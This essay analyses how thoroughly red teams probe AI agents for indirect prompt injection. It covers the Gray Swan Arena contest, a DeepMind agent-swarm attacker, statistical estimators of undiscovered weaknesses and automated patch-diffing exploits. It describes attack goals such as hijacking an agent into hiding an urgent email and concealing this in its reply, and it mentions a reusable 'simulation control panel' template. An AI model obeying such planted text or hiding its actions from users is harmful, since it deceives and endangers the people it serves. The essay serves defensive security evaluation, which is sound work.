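The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena produced one of the most detailed public records of people attacking agents. Gray Swan ran the contest with the US and British institutes and several developers, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times, hijacking all 13 models they attacked.

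Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved tool use, 15 involved coding and 8 involved operating a screen. In each, the agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the competitor wrote text for one fixed place in the material the agent was about to read, such as an email or a code comment. The text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's reply to the user also had to conceal what had happened. In one scenario, the competitor had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail.

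Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but competitors broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These results leave out the four scenarios from a pilot round.

Across all the models, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) from a larger contest that spring. The two contests used different models, scenarios and rules, so the similar rates don't show that agents had failed to improve.

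### Why the successes kept coming

For every model, successes rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues fairly conclude that even the more robust models remain vulnerable to sustained attack, but the linear rise doesn't prove that the supply of new kinds of attack is endless.

The researchers removed an attack as a duplicate only if its text exactly matched another attack on the same model in the same scenario. A competitor who changed one word, or used the same text against another model, could score a new success. If a single template works in 3% of attempts when lightly reworded, a thousand attempts will produce about 30 successes and ten thousand about 300. One weakness is therefore enough to make successes rise in a straight line with attempts.

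Competitors reused templates. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, needed only small changes to work in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The curves for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 bend sharply upwards at about the time competitors discovered widely reusable templates.

Reuse across scenarios may explain only a small part of the total, though. The researchers searched a sample of 2,679 successful attacks for nearly identical ones that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five groups containing 117 attacks, about 4% of the sample. This probably understates the repetition, because the sample included at most nine successes for each pairing of model and scenario, and the search excluded templates reworded many times within one scenario. The organisers also released the scenarios in two main waves, which may have kept the line straight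 by giving competitors new targets after they had used up the easy attacks.

A curve counting distinct kinds of attack would be more informative, but its shape would depend on what counts as a kind. The researchers had a language model describe the tactics in each submission, which produced more than 150,000 descriptions. Software sorted these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which the researchers eventually reduced to 27 strategies. The curve would probably have flattened early in the contest if it counted strategies, but might never have flattened if it counted descriptions.

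### Who found the attacks, and where else they worked

The 50 most active competitors accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes. They averaged roughly 150 successes each, compared with two or three for each of the other 414. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. But if the same 50 people had both the most attempts and the most successes, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else and stood out mainly for their persistence. Either way, the contest could easily have missed a kind of attack that none of those 50 thought of.

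After the contest, the researchers reran the 2,679 sampled attacks against every model. Of the attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A successful attack on a robust model is therefore a good sign that weaker models have the same undiscovered weakness, but even many successful attacks on a weak model are little help in estimating which weaknesses remain undiscovered in a robust one.

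Some successful attacks also failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. At least half of the reruns succeeded on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the more consistent. Competitors' attempts ran only once, so some that failed would probably have worked on another try.

The contest also gave the agent only one turn, in which it could make several tool calls, and the competitor could not follow up. Even with more competitors, nobody could have found a delayed exploit like the one that worked through the office assistant's notes.

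Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because competitors could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would usually know less, but some may be more skilled or persistent than the competitors, so the true rate could be higher.

### Later rounds and a stronger attacker

The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists later rounds of the contest in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. By the autumn, human attacks seemed to be losing their effectiveness against the best models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks carried over from the Arena succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

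Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then built an automated attacker to see whether any weaknesses were left to find. It runs teams of AI agents that attack the same target, share notes and see each other's best attempts. The researchers tested it in 100 simulated scenarios against four versions of Gemini, without the protections that normally surround the model, and several open-weight models. It could hijack even the models that had seemed robust in the Arena. Every target became significantly less resistant when the attacker ran on a more capable model.

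Their attacker had an easier goal than the Arena's competitors, because it only had to cause a tool call unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, it had to make an agent that was booking a tutoring session record someone's vital signs. An agent might make such a call and still refuse to leak a password, so the experiment doesn't show that the attacker could have achieved the Arena's harmful goals. But the targets and goals stayed the same when the researchers improved the attacker, so the extra successes must have come from better searching. A discovery curve can flatten because the current testers have run out of ideas, even if many weaknesses remain.

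### What a run of failures can show

Suppose a red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. After *n* straight failures, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so the team would need about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

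A success rate below 1% can still be dangerous. If an attack works 0.5% of the time, a team that tries it 300 times has a 22% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%, chance of at least one success. The average rate against Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the Arena, was 0.5%, which might not deter an attacker who can cheaply email thousands of assistants.

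In practice, attempts are rarely independent and equally likely to work. In benchmark results shared by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and up to 15 attempts produced at least one success 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the second figure would have been about 38%. Large differences in difficulty between targets could explain the gap, because extra attempts add little when an earlier one has already succeeded or when success is very unlikely.

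The same problem can make a long run of failures look more reassuring than it is. If the 300 failed attempts were 30 rewordings of each of ten ideas, and the wording made no difference, the team tested only ten ideas. The 95% limit would then be 26% instead of 1%, and it would apply to the share of such ideas that work.

Reflection's tests of its Beam model show how much the results depend on the choice of attacks. In one test, with a protective instruction switched on, none of 560 planted messages redirected the agent. The formula would put the success rate below about 0.5%, but every message used the same fixed template. The *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that a result like this doesn't mean a zero failure rate against other attacks. In a separate test with different tasks and agent software, Gray Swan's automated attacker could make up to 200 attempts per scenario and found a working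 injection in most scenarios.

### Kinds of attack seen only once

A red team that has made some successful attacks can estimate how likely the next success is to be of a new kind. The usual method is the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from their wartime codebreaking and Good published in 1953. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of successful attacks.

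Suppose a red team has attacked the office assistant successfully 100 times, using 30 kinds of attack, 12 of which have worked only once. If the team picks one of the 100 successes at random, there is a 12% chance that none of the other 99 is of the same kind. The estimated chance that the next success will be of a new kind is therefore also 12%, so the team should expect to need about eight more successes to find one.

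The 12% doesn't show how many kinds remain, since it could belong to a single fairly common kind or to a hundred rare ones. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum, which is the square of the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by twice the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If twelve kinds have appeared once and six have appeared twice, the minimum is 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 undiscovered kinds. Neither formula accounts for severity, so the missing kinds could be trivial or disastrous.

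Both methods need an accurate record of repeats, which red teams often throw away. In the Arena, removing exact duplicates cleaned up the list of attacks but discarded some of the information needed for these estimates. But if every repeat is kept, a tester who uses a favourite trick 50 times makes the search look more complete than it is. One solution is to count each kind of attack once per tester.

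The Arena's five groups of reusable templates are a small example. Four groups each came from one person, and the fifth came from nine. That makes 13 pairings of a person with a group. Four of those pairings involve a group that only one person found, so the estimate is 4/13, or 31%. Five groups are far too few for a reliable figure, but the result suggests that other people might well have found new templates.

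### Comparing what two teams found

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two searches to estimate the total. Biologists use it to count fish by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many marked fish appear in a second catch.

Suppose human testers find 40 weaknesses in the office assistant, an automated search finds 50, and ten appear on both lists. The automated search found ten of the testers' 40 weaknesses, or a quarter. If it also found a quarter of all the weaknesses, its 50 findings imply a total of 200 (40 × 50 / 10). Together the two methods found 80 different weaknesses (40 + 50 − 10), so an estimated 120 remain undiscovered.

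The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. Seven shared findings would have given a total of about 286, and 14 would have given about 143. Chance alone could easily produce either overlap, and so could mistakes in matching the two lists, since a human tester might describe a flaw in the sharing rules while the software reports the particular call that exploited it.

A larger problem is that the method assumes the teams search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. The table shows what can happen when these assumptions fail. In each row, the system has 200 weaknesses, of which people find 40 and software finds 50.

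| How the teams search | Shared findings | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, across the whole system | 10 | 200 |
| Both in the same half of the system | 20 | 100 |
| Mostly in different parts of the system | 2 | 1,000 |

In the second row, both teams search the same 100 weaknesses and never look at the other 100. People find 40% of those 100 and software finds half, so about 20 of their finds overlap. The estimate is accurate for the half they searched but leaves out the rest. The teams know of 70 weaknesses and would conclude that 30 remain, when the real number is 130.

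The third row could occur if people mostly test business processes and software mostly tests code. The low overlap would then reflect this division of work, and the estimate of what remains unfound would be far too high. If the two shared no findings, the formula would divide by zero.

Teams with the same training, tools or list of known attacks are likely to find the same easy weaknesses, so the estimated total will usually be too low. If a manager has assigned the teams different areas, the estimate will usually be too high. Comparing human and automated teams can introduce both errors at once, because they tend to miss different things but may both ignore whatever the scope excludes. A third team with a different background can help reveal these patterns if it starts without seeing the earlier findings.

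Undiscovered weaknesses are a particular problem when looking for exploit chains. If 200 weaknesses exist and the two teams have found 80, they know 40% of the weaknesses but could examine only 3,160 of the 19,900 pairs, or 16%, and about 6% of the combinations of three. A team that has found many of the individual weaknesses may therefore know only a few of the ways they combine, although these percentages don't measure the share of exploit chains it could find.

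### Why new findings become more expensive

Marcel Böhme applied this kind of reasoning to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018). He treats the inputs a fuzzer generates as samples and the program's behaviours as species, which lets testers use estimators from ecology. Even if a fuzzer has found no vulnerability, many behaviours that appeared only once are a sign that new ones are likely to appear.

A tester could apply the same idea to agents by treating each sequence of tool calls as a species. If 200 sequences appeared exactly once in 10,000 runs, the next run would have about a 2% chance of producing a new one. A harmful outcome that required a new sequence could be no more likely than that. As with the lost document, though, the tester would also need to record the state of the files.

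In *Fuzzing* (2020), Böhme and Brandon Falk used tests of almost 300 open-source programs to examine how many machines it takes to find more bugs. They found that twice as many machines can find the same bugs in about half the time, but that each additional bug found in the same time may require twice as many machines as the last.

This happens because the fuzzer finds the common bugs first, and the kinds left to find are increasingly rare. Suppose the easiest kind of bug appears once in 100 tries, the next once in 200, the next once in 400, and so on. The tenth kind will appear only once in 51,200 tries, while the fuzzer keeps finding the easy ones at a steady rate. So the Arena's lines could stay straight even if the discovery of new kinds of attack slowed sharply.

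The exponential cost applies to a particular search method. A new attacking model, a new tool or a tester from another profession could make a rare weakness easy to find, as a more capable attacker did in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment. When new findings become too expensive, changing the method may help more than buying machines.

### How often others find the same weakness

Overlap also matters when deciding how urgently to fix a known weakness, because an attacker might find it independently. Two studies in 2017 estimated how often this happens with ordinary software flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that had been unknown to the software's makers. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before someone publicly disclosed the underlying flaw. They estimated that outsiders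 would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical collection within a year.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and a widely used encryption library, and estimated that 15% to 20% of them were found independently by at least two people within a year.

The studies looked at different flaws. RAND's came from a collection that skilled exploit developers had kept secret, and may have been unusually hard to find. Herr and colleagues used records of reported bugs in popular software, where many people were already looking. Both studies could also miss discoveries that nobody disclosed. Flaws in agents may be rediscovered more often than either study found if many attackers and testers now search with the same few language models, but neither study can show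 this.

### Attackers with different information

Attackers can search differently from the testers whose results went into an estimate. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, describes attackers who use AI agents during real intrusions. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop*, Google found an exposed server with software that compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch. The software looks for the flaw the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it without human involvement.

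An estimate of how hard a flaw was to find by testing is of little use once the patch is public. A fuzzer might need a million tries to find the flaw, but someone who can see which lines of code the patch changed may need only a few, and can then attack every copy that its owner hasn't updated. Business Standard's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* explains that attackers have long studied patches this way and that AI now automates the work.

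Attackers can also spread their search across many targets. If one installation in 200 has an exploitable combination of settings, a red team that tests a single installation will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who scans 1,000 independent installations has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one vulnerable installation. The tools Google observed suit this approach because they find simple vulnerabilities and try known weaknesses quickly and at scale. However, their traffic makes them easier to detect.

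Google counted 22 exploits of previously unknown flaws in August 2026, up from a monthly average of eight in 2025. But counts of published exploits can be misleading. After PHP's developers patched two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that didn't work appeared online, and security researchers had to check each one.

Google's evidence of fully automated exploitation comes from one server aimed at ordinary websites, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed or whether they work against agents. An agent that runs on its developer's own servers is less exposed to this method, because outsiders can't compare versions of its code and the developer can update every user at once. Open-source agents that people run on their own machines are more exposed, because anyone can read the changes and some users will update late. A red team could test that risk by giving some members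 the latest patches and measuring how quickly they break into a copy that is one update behind.
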